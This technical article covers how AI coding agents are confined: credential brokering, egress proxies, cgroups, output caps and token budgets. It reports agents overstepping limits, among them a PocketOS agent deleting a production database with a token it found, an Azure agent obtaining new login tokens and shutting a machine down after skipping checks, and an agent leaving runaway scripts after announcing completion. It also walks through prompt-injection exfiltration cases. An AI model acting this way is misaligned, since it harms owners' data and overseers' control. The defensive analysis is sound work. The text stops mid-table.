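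An agent is in a similar position when it uses its owner's access while reading text from strangers. Suppose a developer asks an agent to summarise bug reports, and one report contains an instruction to copy a private file into a public comment. The stranger who wrote the report can't open the file but can name it, and the agent can then open it with the developer's authority, as with the billing file.

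Agents are harder to fix than the compiler, whose programmers knew which file name came from the user and which was their own. A model receives the developer's request and the bug report in the same prompt and can't reliably separate them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore recommends viewing prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the centre advises developers to reduce the risk and the impact, and to consider not using a language model where the remaining risk is intolerable.

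The PocketOS case isn't strictly a confused deputy problem, because nobody manipulated the agent. The underlying fault is the same, though, since the agent used authority that was granted for a different purpose. Capabilities would help with both problems, but an agent that needs a capability for the production database can still misuse it.

### Why file and network limits need each other

Egress control limits where a program may send data over the network. In Claude Code's sandbox on Linux, commands have no network connection of their own. They can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against a list of allowed domains. The list starts empty. NVIDIA's AI Red Team considers egress control mandatory. NVIDIA also recommends restricting the servers that look up internet addresses, because programs can hide data in the look-ups.

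File and network limits can each fail without the other, even though either one should be enough to stop an agent from reading a password file and sending it somewhere. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read most files by default, so the network limit is the only barrier to leaking them. Anthropic warns that if a user turns off file isolation, a command could change a startup or settings file and gain wider access the next time something runs.

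The list of allowed domains covers only sandboxed commands, so Claude Code's built-in web tool needs its own permission rules.

In Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026, an employee pasted a prompt into Claude Code with instructions to read the user's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times. This was a single prompt written to succeed, so the result is weak evidence of how often such attacks work in general. Either blocking the address or making the credentials unreadable would have stopped all 24 leaks.

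### The leak through an approved domain

A list of allowed domains can let data out even when it works as designed. Claude Cowork's list included the address of Anthropic's API, which the product needs to work. A third party reported an attack that used this address. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on the list.

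Anthropic used to treat the list of allowed addresses as places that Claude could safely contact. It now treats each entry as permission to use every function available at that address. Allowing access to its API for conversations with the model had also allowed file uploads to anyone's account. Similarly, letting an agent download a library from a code-hosting site may also let it publish files there.

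Anthropic's fix was a second proxy that inspects requests to Anthropic's API and accepts only those carrying the session's access token. It runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer's program. However, a proxy inside the machine is probably easier for hostile code to interfere with than one outside it.

The attack never used the victim's credentials, so better protection of those credentials wouldn't have stopped it. The three incidents called for different controls.

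| Incident | List of allowed domains | Keys the agent can't read | Tokens limited to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS deletion | Helps only if Railway's API is off the list | Stops the agent from using the key it found | Stops the deletion |
| Phishing exercise | Stops the upload | Stops the theft | Limits what a thief can do |
| Cowork leak | Fails, since the domain is approved | No effect, since the key is the attacker's | No effect, unless the proxy also rejects other tokens |

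### Keys outside the sandbox, and narrower ones inside

NVIDIA recommends starting a sandbox with few or no credentials and adding only those the task needs, preferably through a broker that issues short-lived tokens. The broker or proxy can also keep the real key outside the sandbox. According to Anthropic, the sandbox in the cloud version of Claude Code holds only a limited credential for a proxy. When the agent uploads code, the proxy checks details such as the destination branch, attaches the real token and passes the request to GitHub.

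Miller and colleagues describe a similar way to withdraw a capability. The owner gives out a reference to an intermediary that forwards requests, and can later stop the forwarding. The holder still has the reference, but it no longer gives access to anything.

On a developer's own machine, Claude Code can block commands from reading a credential or give them a placeholder instead. The proxy then replaces the placeholder with the real key in requests to approved addresses. Users have to list the credentials to protect, because Claude Code has no built-in list.

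Hiding a key prevents theft but not misuse. If a proxy had attached PocketOS's account-wide token to every request, the agent could have deleted the database without seeing the token. The key's permissions also need to be limited in scope and duration. Cowork gives each session its own limited token, which can expire or be cancelled without affecting the user's login. An expiry date would have helped at PocketOS if the token had expired before the agent found it, but it can't prevent a mistake that takes nine seconds and uses a token issued for the current task.

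Read-only access is often the simplest limit. An agent that investigates slow database queries does not need to change the data, and a read-only login prevents it from doing so whatever commands the model generates. The agent can still leak what it reads, so it also needs egress control.

Deleting backups should require a different credential from deleting the original data. Crane demanded that Railway store backups away from the original data, but a copy in another city is still at risk if the same token can delete both. Railway's disaster backups survived a request that had made the customer's ordinary backups unavailable. Railway has since delayed the deletion of backups and made volume deletions through its API reversible for 48 hours, as they already were on its website.

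### The Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft combined several of these measures in its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in companies' cloud systems. In August 2026, Microsoft described four incidents, none involving an attacker, that led it to redesign the agent.

- When its GitHub token expired, the agent read the harness's source code, reconstructed the login process and asked a researcher to complete it. It then saved the new tokens for later use.
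- Lacking a tool for reading images, it sent a test screenshot to a free text-recognition service on the public internet.
- It found a customer's secret in a code repository, quoted it in a report and stored it in its memory with a note never to use it.
- It was supposed to run five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third, and the agent shut the machine down anyway because the situation resembled an earlier one.

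The original design ran the harness, the credentials and the code written by the model on the same machine. Microsoft moved the model's code and tools into a separate microVM, with the harness and the real credentials outside it and outgoing connections blocked unless a rule allows them. Under the new rule, the sandbox "can use credentials, but it can't possess them". A request now goes through these steps:

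1. A tool such as Git asks for a credential in the usual way and receives a handle, a placeholder that is useless anywhere else.
2. The tool sends its request, with the handle, to a proxy outside the microVM.
3. The proxy checks that the handle belongs to the current tool call, that the destination and operation match what the system approved, and that nothing has used the handle before.
4. The proxy replaces the handle with a short-lived credential and forwards the request.

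A handle for one repository doesn't work for another on the same site. It resembles a capability because it ties permission to a particular resource and operation.

The design also addresses the confused deputy problem that arises when a team shares one agent. A junior employee might use the agent to do something their own account doesn't permit, or plant a false "lesson" in its memory that affects an administrator's later session. Microsoft therefore selects the tools, memory and credentials for each session according to the role of the person asking, so that the agent may have less authority than that person but never more.

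A permitted request can still return a password as ordinary data, for example in a configuration file, so Microsoft's product documentation overstates the protection when it says the arrangement makes credential theft "structurally impossible". Microsoft acknowledges this risk in its article and says it is testing a filter to remove such secrets before they reach the model. Its documentation on network settings lists unrestricted outgoing access as the default, although Microsoft recommends that mode only for short-lived test environments without sensitive data. Customers should therefore check the setting before relying on the blocked connections described in the article.

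Microsoft publishes no failure rates from before and after the redesign, but it reports finding further gaps. In one case, it had blocked an action in one tool, but the agent could still perform it through another.

### The cost in autonomy and set-up

None of these credential controls would have prevented the fourth incident, in which the agent had permission to shut down the machine and used it wrongly. Microsoft currently lets the agent read freely, requires a person's approval for every change and forbids deletion. The company admits that this limits the agent's usefulness, since a person who approves every meaningful action is still running the system. It is building a separate guard that would let low-risk changes proceed based on the operation, its target and the evidence for it. The guard might let the agent restart a test machine with a confirmed fault, but it would not let the agent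 shut down a production machine after incomplete checks. Microsoft says this is the least settled part of its design.

Narrow permissions also create work when a task turns out to need more access. If the SRE agent's account lacks permission for an operation, the agent can ask the user to approve it and then carry it out with the user's credentials, which the system doesn't keep. This avoids giving the agent broad permanent access, but it brings back approval prompts and relies on users who may be tired or hurried.

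Setting up the limits takes effort too. According to a Microsoft onboarding guide, an administrator needs broad rights over a company's Azure subscription to assign the agent narrow ones. Claude Code's placeholders work only if the proxy can decrypt the traffic, which requires an experimental setting. On macOS, Claude Code blocks a masked credential file altogether, so tools that need the file stop working in the sandbox. Plain SSH connections and most database drivers can't use Claude Code's proxy.

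Developers under time pressure often skip this work and use whatever key they have, particularly if the service offers a broad one first. Abdelwahab says this is what happened with PocketOS's token. Hosting companies could spare developers much of this work by making narrow tokens the default. Until they do, a small company can protect itself considerably without a proxy by giving the agent a read-only database login and keeping a backup that only a separate account can delete.

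## Limits on memory, processor time, processes and disk space

An agent with a read-only database login and no internet access can still freeze the computer it runs on. A test may keep allocating memory, or a log may grow until it fills the disk. Neither needs special permission, because every program may use some memory and write some files. Most sandboxes do not limit these amounts. For example, bubblewrap and Seatbelt control which files a command can open, but not how much memory it can use. A virtual machine is an exception, since its owner sets its memory and disk size in advance.

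Agents are prone to this problem because they work in loops. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) warns that an agent's iteration limits, retry caps and timeouts may be missing, switched off or applied to only part of a loop. For instance, a tool that gives up after three attempts will still make 150 if the agent calls it 50 times. An attacker can provoke such a loop with a document or bug report that makes the agent repeat a step.

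Some loops keep running after the agent has finished its task. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers tried to get agents to waste resources. One agent, Ash, received a monitoring request, started two background scripts with no end condition, and announced "Setup Complete!" When the user asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly predicted that this would waste resources and that the scripts would be hard to stop, but it left the existing two running. Because the researchers were trying to cause this behaviour, their results don't show how common it is.

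### Protecting the neighbours and protecting the task

For security, resource limits are meant to stop one agent from starving everything else on the machine. Cloud providers need this because they run agents for many customers on shared hardware, and a laptop user's browser and editor need the same protection. For reliability, the limits are meant to stop one bad step from ending the whole task. *EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) lists timeouts as reliability features of its open-source agent framework and the sandbox for running code as a security feature.

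A single limit around the whole agent is enough for security, provided the agent can't raise it. But it can make the agent less reliable, because a test that uses too much memory may crash the agent that started it.

### Limits on one process

The oldest mechanism on Unix systems is the resource limit, or rlimit, which applies to each process separately. The Linux man-pages' *getrlimit(2)* describes a soft and a hard value for each resource. The kernel enforces the soft value, which a process can raise as far as the hard value. An ordinary process can lower its hard value but cannot raise it. Child processes inherit these limits, so a harness that sets them on its shell also sets them on every command the shell runs.

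Rlimits are a poor fit for agents, for a different reason with each resource:

- Memory: every process gets the full allowance. If a test runner starts eight workers under a 2 GB limit, they can use 16 GB between them. The limit also counts the memory addresses a program reserves, which can far exceed the memory it uses. Linux still lists a limit on physical memory, but it has no effect in current versions.
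- Processor time: the kernel counts only the seconds a process spends computing. A script that checks a file once a minute and sleeps in between could run for months before reaching the limit.
- Processes: the kernel compares the limit with everything running under the same user ID. If an agent shares its user's account and the limit is 100, a browser and an editor may already exceed it, and the agent's shell can't start a single command. The limit doesn't apply to administrators.

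### Limits on a group of processes

A control group, or cgroup, applies one shared limit to a process and everything it starts, so the eight test workers would have 2 GB between them. The Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2* defines four settings that matter for agents.

- `cpu.max` sets how much processor time the group gets in each period. A group that uses up its share has to wait for the next period.
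- `memory.high` is a soft memory limit. Above it, the kernel slows the group down and tries to reclaim memory, but never kills a process for crossing it.
- `memory.max` is a hard memory limit. If the group reaches it and the kernel can't free enough memory, the kernel's out-of-memory killer ends a process inside the group. It can also end the whole group at once, so that no half-working job remains.
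- `pids.max` limits the number of processes. It guards against fork bombs, programs that keep starting copies of themselves and usually exhaust the supply of processes before they reach a memory limit.

The soft limit works best when another program watches the group and decides whether to grant it more memory or stop it. Otherwise, a command that needs more memory than the limit allows may run very slowly indefinitely.

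Memory, processor time, processes and disk space have no limits by default, so somebody has to set limits. The easiest way is to run the agent in a container. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* gives an example of a hardened container limited to 2 GB of memory, two processors and 100 processes.

A cgroup limits only processes that start inside it. *Agents of Chaos* describes a request to relay messages that led to a cron job with no end date. A cron job is a command that the system runs on a schedule. The system's scheduling service starts these commands, so on an ordinary Linux machine they run outside the agent's cgroup and its limits. Containers that an agent starts through the host's Docker service also run outside those limits. If the agent runs inside a virtual machine, the cron jobs and containers it creates there are still subject to the machine's overall limits.

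### Disk space

Cgroups can limit how fast a group of processes reads and writes, but not how much disk space it fills. A disk quota, enforced by the file system, caps the space that one user or project may occupy. Without a quota, an agent can fill the disk and stop other programs from saving data. If the agent runs under the user's account, a quota on that account protects other accounts but not the user, whose own files count towards the same total. Protecting the user too requires giving the agent a separate account with its own quota, a project quota or its own disk volume.

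Anthropic's example container avoids the disk almost entirely. Most of its file system is read-only, and the agent can write to two temporary folders, capped at 100 MB and 500 MB. These folders exist only in memory, and the kernel counts their contents towards the container's 2 GB memory limit. If the agent fills both, its programs have about 1.4 GB left.

### Timeouts

A timeout limits elapsed time, so it also stops commands that are waiting or asleep. Shell commands in Claude Code time out after two minutes by default, according to documentation hosted by Mintlify. The harness then kills the command and returns an error to the model. The model can request a longer limit for a particular command, up to a maximum, and users can change the default. Anthropic's *Environment variables* uses five minutes as an example.

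Servers and large builds need longer, so Claude Code can run them in the background. Aident's *Claude Code Background Task Dies at 30 Minutes* notes that Anthropic documents that background commands stop automatically when their output exceeds 5 GB or when Claude Code exits, but documents no time limit. A monitoring script that produces little output could therefore run for the whole session.

The session may have no time limit either. Anthropic's *Hosting the Agent SDK*, a guide for developers who build their own agents on Claude Code, says that sessions don't time out on their own and recommends setting a maximum number of rounds. This maximum stops an agent that keeps calling tools, but not one that is waiting for a single call to finish, so developers need a time limit as well.

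### What the agent sees

An agent can respond sensibly to a limit only if it can tell which limit it has reached.

| Limit | Effect on the command | What the agent typically sees |
|---|---|---|
| Memory rlimit | Requests for memory fail | An out-of-memory error from the program |
| Processor-time rlimit | The kernel ends the process | A message that it exceeded its processor time |
| `cpu.max` or `memory.high` | The command slows down | A longer wait, perhaps followed by a timeout |
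| `memory.max` | The kernel kills a process | "Killed", often with no reason, or nothing if the harness dies too |
| Process limit | New processes fail to start | "Resource temporarily unavailable" |
| Disk quota | Writes fail | "Disk quota exceeded" |
| Timeout | The harness kills the command | An error from the harness |

An agent that exceeds its disk quota gets a clear error message, so it can delete its temporary files and try again. The message "Killed", which can appear when a process exceeds its memory limit, is much less helpful. An agent repairing a program may mistake it for another symptom of the bug, change code that was fine and run the same oversized test again.

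### How much memory coding agents use

Choosing a memory limit requires knowing how much memory agents normally use. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) sampled Claude Code's memory and processor use once a second during 144 runs of software engineering tasks from the SWE-rebench benchmark. They used GLM-4.7-Flash, running on a local graphics processor, for 111 tasks, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a cloud model, for 33 of the same tasks. Each run had its own container with no resource limits, on a machine with 24 processor cores and 128 GB of memory.

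The harness used a steady 185 MB or so of memory. Commands such as tests and package installations raised this to between 500 MB and 2 GB, usually for only one or two seconds. In the Haiku runs, tool calls took up 28.5% of the time but contained 98.5% of the memory bursts, defined as use above 300 MB. The pattern was weaker with GLM, where 67.3% of bursts fell within tool calls.

The most extreme task involved pydicom, a library for medical images. Memory peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times its average of 264 MB. This ratio appears in the paper's abstract, but it describes only one task. Across all tasks, peak memory ranged from 197 MB to about 4 GB. Since the researchers sampled once a second, they may have missed shorter, higher peaks.

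Memory use depended on what the command did, not on which tool the agent called. Git operations added 13.5 MB on average, while the 95th percentile for test runs under Haiku was 518 MB, so a single memory limit for the shell tool can't suit both. Processor time was rarely scarce, as the agents used on average 13.2% of one core with Haiku and 7.6% with GLM.

Zheng and colleagues also found retry loops in 85% of the Haiku runs and 97% of the GLM runs. They defined a loop as three or more shell calls in a row that run the same test command. The loops took up 7.4% of execution time with Haiku and 20.5% with GLM, and the longest had 56 attempts. Memory sometimes built up from one attempt to the next, by as much as 502 MB, so a limit that was adequate for the first attempt might be too low for a later one. But the definition is broad. Programmers also run the same test after every edit, so many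 of these loops may have been ordinary work.

Past runs may be a poor guide to future ones. When the researchers ran one task three times, the agent wrote three different solutions, in 402, 222 and 259 seconds. This test was small and measured time rather than memory. The study also covers only one harness, one benchmark and one machine. Its finding that memory use rises in short bursts probably applies more widely, because compilers and test suites behave that way whether a person or an agent starts them, but the exact numbers may not.

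### Thirty-two agents or nearly 500

Suppose a company wants to run as many agents as possible on the researchers' 128 GB machine. If it reserves 4 GB for each agent, which is nearly the highest peak, the machine holds 32. Those agents use an average of 264 MB each, or less than 9 GB in total, so over 90% of the memory is idle most of the time. If the company reserves only 264 MB for each, it can fit nearly 500 agents, but a hard limit at that level would kill commands during ordinary bursts.

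Anthropic's hosting guide suggests 1 GiB of memory for a newly started agent, but it tells developers to measure the peak memory use of a typical full session and divide the host's available memory by that figure to work out how many agents it can run. The guide's prices help to explain this caution. A minimal container costs about $0.05 an hour, while one long session can use dollars' worth of tokens. For a company with a few dozen agents, idle memory is cheaper than lost work. The trade-off between them matters more to providers that run thousands of agents.

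There is plenty of room between the two extremes, because agents rarely all burst at once. Zheng and colleagues report that demand is at its peak less than 2% of the time. With 200 agents on the machine, each averaging 264 MB, about 75 GB would remain for bursts, enough for roughly 20 agents to reach 4 GB together. If bursts came at random, only about four agents would burst at a time. The calculation fails if the company starts 200 copies of the same job at the same moment, since their test phases may coincide. Setting soft limits that add up to more than the available memory is "a viable strategy", according to the Linux kernel documentation. On the rare occasions when too many agents burst at once, soft limits slow some of them down instead of killing them.

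### What a killed task loses

According to Zheng and colleagues, killing an agent destroys its context, which is everything the model has read and worked out over minutes of work. Starting a container took 31–48% of total task time in their runs, and the restarted agent may take a different route to a different solution.

Their claim that nobody can save this context is too strong. Claude Code writes a transcript of each session to disk, and Anthropic lets developers copy it to permanent storage and resume from it elsewhere. The copy doesn't include the files the agent was working on, which need their own backup. How much is lost also depends on what is killed. If the kernel kills only the test, the agent can carry on, but some platforms shut down the whole container.

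Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents' work at the command line, on a system that killed any container that exceeded the memory recommended for its task, even for a moment. Anthropic then compared six resource settings with the same model and harness. Infrastructure errors caused 5.8% of tasks to fail at the strict limit, 2.1% with three times the recommended resources, and 0.5% with no cap.

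Up to the threefold setting, the agent's success rate barely changed, because most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. Above that setting, success rose by almost 4 percentage points, more than the fall in errors could explain. The extra memory let the agent use approaches that were impossible before. In one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of data-analysis libraries and ran out of memory before writing any code, though a solution using Python's standard library would have stayed within the limit.

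Anthropic recommends setting the kill threshold for memory above the guaranteed amount, to leave room for short bursts. A threshold of three times the guarantee worked for this benchmark, though the company says the right multiple will vary. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used the same method to set resources for version 4.0 and gave every task an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely or never reach. Limits this generous suit a benchmark meant to measure ability, but an operator whose machine has other tenants still needs a firm ceiling.

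### A limit for each tool call

AgentCgroup, a system proposed by Zheng and colleagues, replaces the single limit around the agent with a hierarchy. Each agent has a cgroup with an overall budget, and each shell command gets a temporary cgroup inside it. A small wrapper around the shell, which requires no changes to the harness, creates the inner group, moves the command into it, records the command's peak memory and removes the group afterwards.

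The outer group protects other tenants, and the inner groups let the system stop a runaway test without killing the agent that started it.

When memory runs short, AgentCgroup slows low-priority commands, then freezes them, and kills them only as a last resort. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small, checked programs inside the kernel. Zheng and colleagues argue that a controller outside the kernel would miss bursts in memory use because it needs tens of milliseconds to react. That seems overstated for bursts lasting one or two seconds. Even at the fastest growth they measured, about 3 GB a second, memory use would rise by 150 MB in 50 milliseconds, which a modest reserve could absorb.

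The design also lets the agent and the wrapper communicate. Before running a command, the agent can declare that it expects high or low memory use, and the wrapper sets the soft limit accordingly. If the system has to kill the command, the wrapper adds a plain-language message to the error output with the peak memory use and a suggestion to reduce the command's scope. Instead of just "Killed", an agent might read that its test suite reached 2 GB, and then run one test file at a time. A wrong declaration can't harm other tenants because the outer budget still applies.

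The evaluation of AgentCgroup tested only its kernel part. The researchers replayed memory recordings from two earlier runs at 50 times their original speed, on a smaller machine with 16 GB of memory. They ran one recording at high priority alongside two copies of the other at low priority, and the three processes together needed about 1,233 MB. With 1,100 MB available, an ordinary system killed one of the low-priority processes, while AgentCgroup let all three finish and made the high-priority one 2.8% slower. With 1,300 MB, AgentCgroup reduced the high-priority process's 95th-percentile wait for memory by 29%, from 70.97 to 50.14 milliseconds, but this doesn't mean that tasks finished 29% sooner.

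No live agent took part, so there is no evidence yet that agents predict their memory needs well or make good use of the feedback. The prototype also relied on kernel changes that Linux developers were still reviewing. But a separate cgroup for each command and a readable error message need only standard Linux features, so a harness developer could add them without waiting for the kernel changes.

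## Limits on file size, tool output and token spending

A test suite that stays well within its memory limit can still print 100,000 characters of messages. The harness adds this text to the model's prompt as roughly 25,000 tokens. It usually sends each tool result again with every later call to the model, so one large result can raise the cost of a whole session. A large result also slows each call and uses up space in the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once.

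### What one large result costs

Large results are easy to produce. According to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Output Control* (2026), an independent guide, printing one big log file can use tens of thousands of tokens. Suppose a command returns 25,000 tokens and the agent then makes 40 more calls to the model. Providers bill for the full input of every call, so this result adds

25,000 × 40 = 1,000,000

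input tokens. If the harness had cut the result to 5,000 tokens, it would have added 200,000.

Results also accumulate, because the harness resends each one with every later call. If an agent receives a new result of *r* tokens before each of 40 calls, the harness sends the first result 40 times, the second 39 times and the last once, for a total of *r* × (40 + 39 + … + 1), or 820*r*, tokens. At 5,000 tokens per result, that is 4.1 million tokens. Doubling the number of calls to 80 raises the total to 3,240*r*, nearly four times as many tokens.

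Caching reduces the bill. A provider can store its processing of a prompt and charge less to reuse it when the next prompt begins with the same text, as an agent's prompts normally do. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, for example, the 25,000-token result would cost as much as 25,000 + 39 × 2,500 = 122,500 ordinary tokens. The 5,000-token version would cost as much as 24,500, so the cap would still save four-fifths. Cached text also takes up as much of the context window as any other text. Some ordinary actions invalidate the cache, and the provider then charges full price for the entire history on the next call. Anthropic's *claude code docs map* lists switching models, changing the effort level, and connecting or removing an outside tool server among these actions.

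When the history gets too long, the harness replaces older parts with a summary, a step called compaction. OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* for Codex sets the threshold at 64,000 tokens for a model with a 128,000-token window, so three results of 25,000 tokens would trigger it. Compaction stops old results from adding to the bill, but it can lose the user's instructions. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.152.0 Stable* reports that after compaction in an earlier version of Codex, agents overwrote files they had been told to protect. OpenAI released a fix on 1 September 2026. Capping tool output delays compaction, so such instructions are more likely to stay in the prompt.

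### Caps on what a tool returns

Claude Code's read tool returns at most 25,000 tokens per call by default and won't read a whole file larger than 256 KB, according to Anthropic. The model can read a larger file in pages by specifying a starting line and a number of lines. Since version 2.1.296, it can also request a whole large file in one call, limited only by the space left in the context window. The default cap therefore prevents accidental waste, but the model can bypass it.

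Codex has a general limit on how much output it stores from any tool, which OpenAI's sample settings put at 12,000 tokens. Version 0.152.0 added separate limits for individual tools from outside servers. Vaughan says a code search may need 80,000 tokens to return all its matches, while a list of chat channels needs fewer than 2,000. He recommends a low general limit with exceptions for the tools that need more. Under OpenAI's sample settings, a single 80,000-token result would exceed the compaction threshold. Anthropic's documentation from May 2026 says Claude Code displays a warning when an outside tool returns more than 10,000 tokens.

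Some file-size caps protect the computer's memory but do little to keep input within the model's context window. EffGen, the framework by Srivastava and colleagues, limits file reads to 10 MB so that large logs don't exhaust memory. When it has no exact token count, EffGen estimates four characters per token, which makes 10 MB about 2.5 million tokens. That is roughly 80 times the 32,000-token window of the largest models it was designed for. EffGen summarises older messages as the window fills but keeps recent ones word for word, so file reads need a separate, much lower cap. EffGen also limits each write to 10 MB, but an agent can write many files, so this doesn't replace a disk quota.

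The table converts several caps into tokens using EffGen's estimate, but the true figures vary with the text. The limits for pi, a coding agent harness, come from tool definitions in *Worse Together* (2026), and those for Everruns, another harness, come from its *Read Tools & Context Economy*.

| Tool | Limit per call | Approximate tokens | Response to larger content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, file read | 25,000 tokens | 25,000 | First page and a notice, or an error if the file exceeds 256 KB |
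| Claude Code, shell command | 30,000 characters read back | 7,500 | File path and preview, or an excerpt if the command failed |
| Codex, any tool | 12,000 tokens (sample value) | 12,000 | Truncates |
| pi, file read | 2,000 lines or 50 KB | 12,500 | Truncates; the agent can continue from a given line |
| Everruns, shell command | About 2 KiB | 500 | Truncates and saves the full output |
| EffGen, file read | 10 MB | 2,500,000 | Partial result and a warning |

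Good search tools reduce the need for large reads. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) describes a system in which a search returns up to 25 matches by default, each with its line number, and the read tool accepts a range of lines. An agent looking for one setting in a long file can search for it and then read only the surrounding lines.

Claude Code can also hand bulky work to a subagent, a second agent with its own context window that returns only its final result. Suppose a subagent keeps a 25,000-token log in its prompt for three calls and reports back in 500 tokens. The log adds 75,000 input tokens, and the report adds 20,000 over the main agent's next 40 calls. The total is 95,000 tokens plus the subagent's instructions, compared with a million if the main agent had kept the log in its prompt for those 40 calls.

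### Refusing, truncating or saving

A harness can refuse oversized content, return part of it with a warning, or save it to disk and show a preview. Claude Code does all three, depending on the tool and the size.

Refusal is the response an agent is least likely to misunderstand, because the agent receives no text that it could mistake for the whole file. However, the agent has to make an extra call, even when the first page would have been enough. Refusal also works only if the agent has another way to get the content, so Claude Code's error message includes instructions to read a portion of the file or search for specific text.

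Truncation gives the agent some output immediately, but the harness has to select which part to keep. Keeping the beginning is sensible for source code, since the agent can then page through the rest, but in a build log the important error may be near the end. An August 2025 version of Anthropic's *Claude Code settings* says that Claude Code removed the middle of long command output. This keeps both ends of a log but loses any error in between, so the agent may have to rerun the command to see it.

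Saving the output avoids a second run, which is especially useful if the command took an hour or changed something. The agent can search the saved file for the error without reading the rest, but it needs a tool that can open the file. In a thread on Cursor's forum, *MCP file-read tool endlessly chains temp files for large outputs*, a reply to a user's report explains that Cursor saved outputs over 100,000 characters to temporary files that its read tool couldn't handle. Reading them through an outside tool produced another oversized result, which Cursor saved in turn. The suggested workaround was to have the outside tool filter the content before returning it.

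Saving command output to a file is usually the best of the three options, provided that the agent can page through the file. If the content is already in a file on disk, returning the first page with a clear notice that there is more works as well, without making a second copy.

### Editing text the agent has not seen

Truncation makes an agent unreliable when the harness doesn't flag it. Suppose a settings file has 3,500 lines and the read tool returns only the first 2,000 without a warning. An agent that checks the file for passwords may report that there are none when one is on line 3,000. If the agent rewrites the whole file to make a small correction, it deletes the last 1,500 lines. A more capable model would make the same mistakes, because nothing in its prompt shows that any text is missing.

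The notice should therefore state how much is missing and how to get it. Everruns gives the agent the file's total number of lines, and the read tool in *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a benchmark of agents' efficiency, returns information for continuing the read. Claude Code's search tool can count every match even when it lists only some of them. Before version 2.1.208, the tool reported "No files found" if it rejected a search pattern as invalid, even when the text was there.

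A harness can also block edits to files the agent has only partly read, in case the model overlooks the notice. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) rejects any change to an existing file unless it has recorded a full read of that file. Like other checks inside file tools, this one doesn't cover shell commands.

Claude Code's version of this rule is less strict. A read that ended with a "partial view" notice doesn't count as having read the file, but viewing a few lines with a shell command such as `head` does. Newer Claude models can edit some files without reading them. The edit tool limits the damage because it replaces only text that the model quotes exactly. That text must appear only once in the file, unless the edit is set to replace every occurrence. An edit based on a partial read can still be wrong, for example if it contradicts a later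 line, but it won't delete the unread part of the file.

### From caps per call to a total budget

A cap per call doesn't limit the number of calls, so an agent that may read 25,000 tokens at a time can still read a million-token file in 40 calls. Memory limits on single processes have the same problem, because an agent can start more processes. Cgroups solve it by limiting the total memory of a group of processes. A cumulative budget does the same for tokens by counting everything the agent has used since the task or the day began.

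None of the Claude Code and Codex size limits described above is a cumulative budget. Codex's compaction threshold limits the history sent with each call, but an agent can keep making calls. Claude Code lets users set a maximum number of rounds for a subagent, but this limits the total only loosely. With a 128,000-token window, 40 rounds could use 40 × 128,000 = 5.12 million input tokens. EffGen's server does have a cumulative limit, a daily budget cap.

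A spending limit that the provider enforces on the key itself applies even when the key is used outside the harness. The thieves who used AI keys stolen from Railway's customers did not need those customers' harnesses, so a budget inside a harness would not have stopped them. The provider's limit also covers an agent that starts a second program with the same key.

### Budgets that an agent cannot renew

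*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a cumulative budget designed to withstand attackers who control some of what an agent reads. It considers three ways to inflate spending. Oversized content makes the next prompts longer, persistent content stays in the history and adds to every later call, and repeated errors keep the agent retrying without progress. The attack can succeed even if the agent finishes its task, because the owner still pays for the wasted tokens. The paper cites a study in which the cost of a query rose by up to 658 times. The same three problems also arise by accident, from a build with verbose output, an old log left in the history or a broken server.

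The framework puts a trusted program, the Host, in charge of the task. The agent can call models and tools only through the Host's gateway.

1. The Host divides the task into fixed subtasks, such as finding a customer's order and then refunding it. The agent can plan freely within a subtask but can't create new ones.
2. Each subtask receives a token budget once. Retrying, restarting or renaming the subtask doesn't renew it.
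3. Before each call to the model, the gateway reserves enough tokens for the whole input and the longest permitted output. If the budget can't cover that, the gateway doesn't send the call.
4. After the call, the gateway charges the tokens actually used and returns the rest to the budget.
5. The Host checks the company's own records to confirm that the subtask is complete, then passes a short set of facts to the next one. The old conversation doesn't carry over.

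For example, suppose a subtask has 100,000 tokens left, and its next call has an input of 30,000 tokens and a maximum output of 16,000. The gateway reserves 46,000. If the model writes only 2,000 tokens, the call costs 32,000 and leaves 68,000. A system that checked the budget only after each call could overspend on the last one. Here, the total stays within the overall cap *H*, because every token in it belongs to exactly one of five accounts:

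*H* = spent + reserved + held by subtasks + unallocated + recovery pool

The Host sets the budgets from earlier runs without attacks. For each subtask in those runs, it calculates the smallest starting balance that would have been enough, including the reservations. It then takes a high percentile of these figures, adjusts it upwards if necessary and adds a 2% margin. The published formula requires at least 19 example tasks. Subtasks in the same area of work normally receive the same budget, so the budget has to be large enough for the most demanding subtasks. An attacker can therefore waste more tokens on an easy subtask before the budget stops the agent.

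The recovery pool is for subtasks that run out of tokens, get stuck in a loop or fail because of a temporary fault. In the experiments it held 10% of the overall cap and allowed three attempts per task. All subtasks share it, and nothing can refill it. If interrupted subtasks received new ordinary budgets instead, an attacker could get more tokens by causing interruptions. Before a retry, the Host checks whether the interrupted action took effect, so the agent doesn't issue the same refund twice.

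### What the budgets saved

Chen and colleagues tested the framework on 127 tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents use tools to handle simulated customer service for airlines, shops and other businesses. The comparison agent had the same list of subtasks but no budgets, gateway limits or recovery pool. The table gives the results for the model Qwen3.8-Flash, with each attack at its highest intensity.

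| Condition | Average tokens per task, without and with the framework | Tasks completed, without and with the framework |
|---|---|---|
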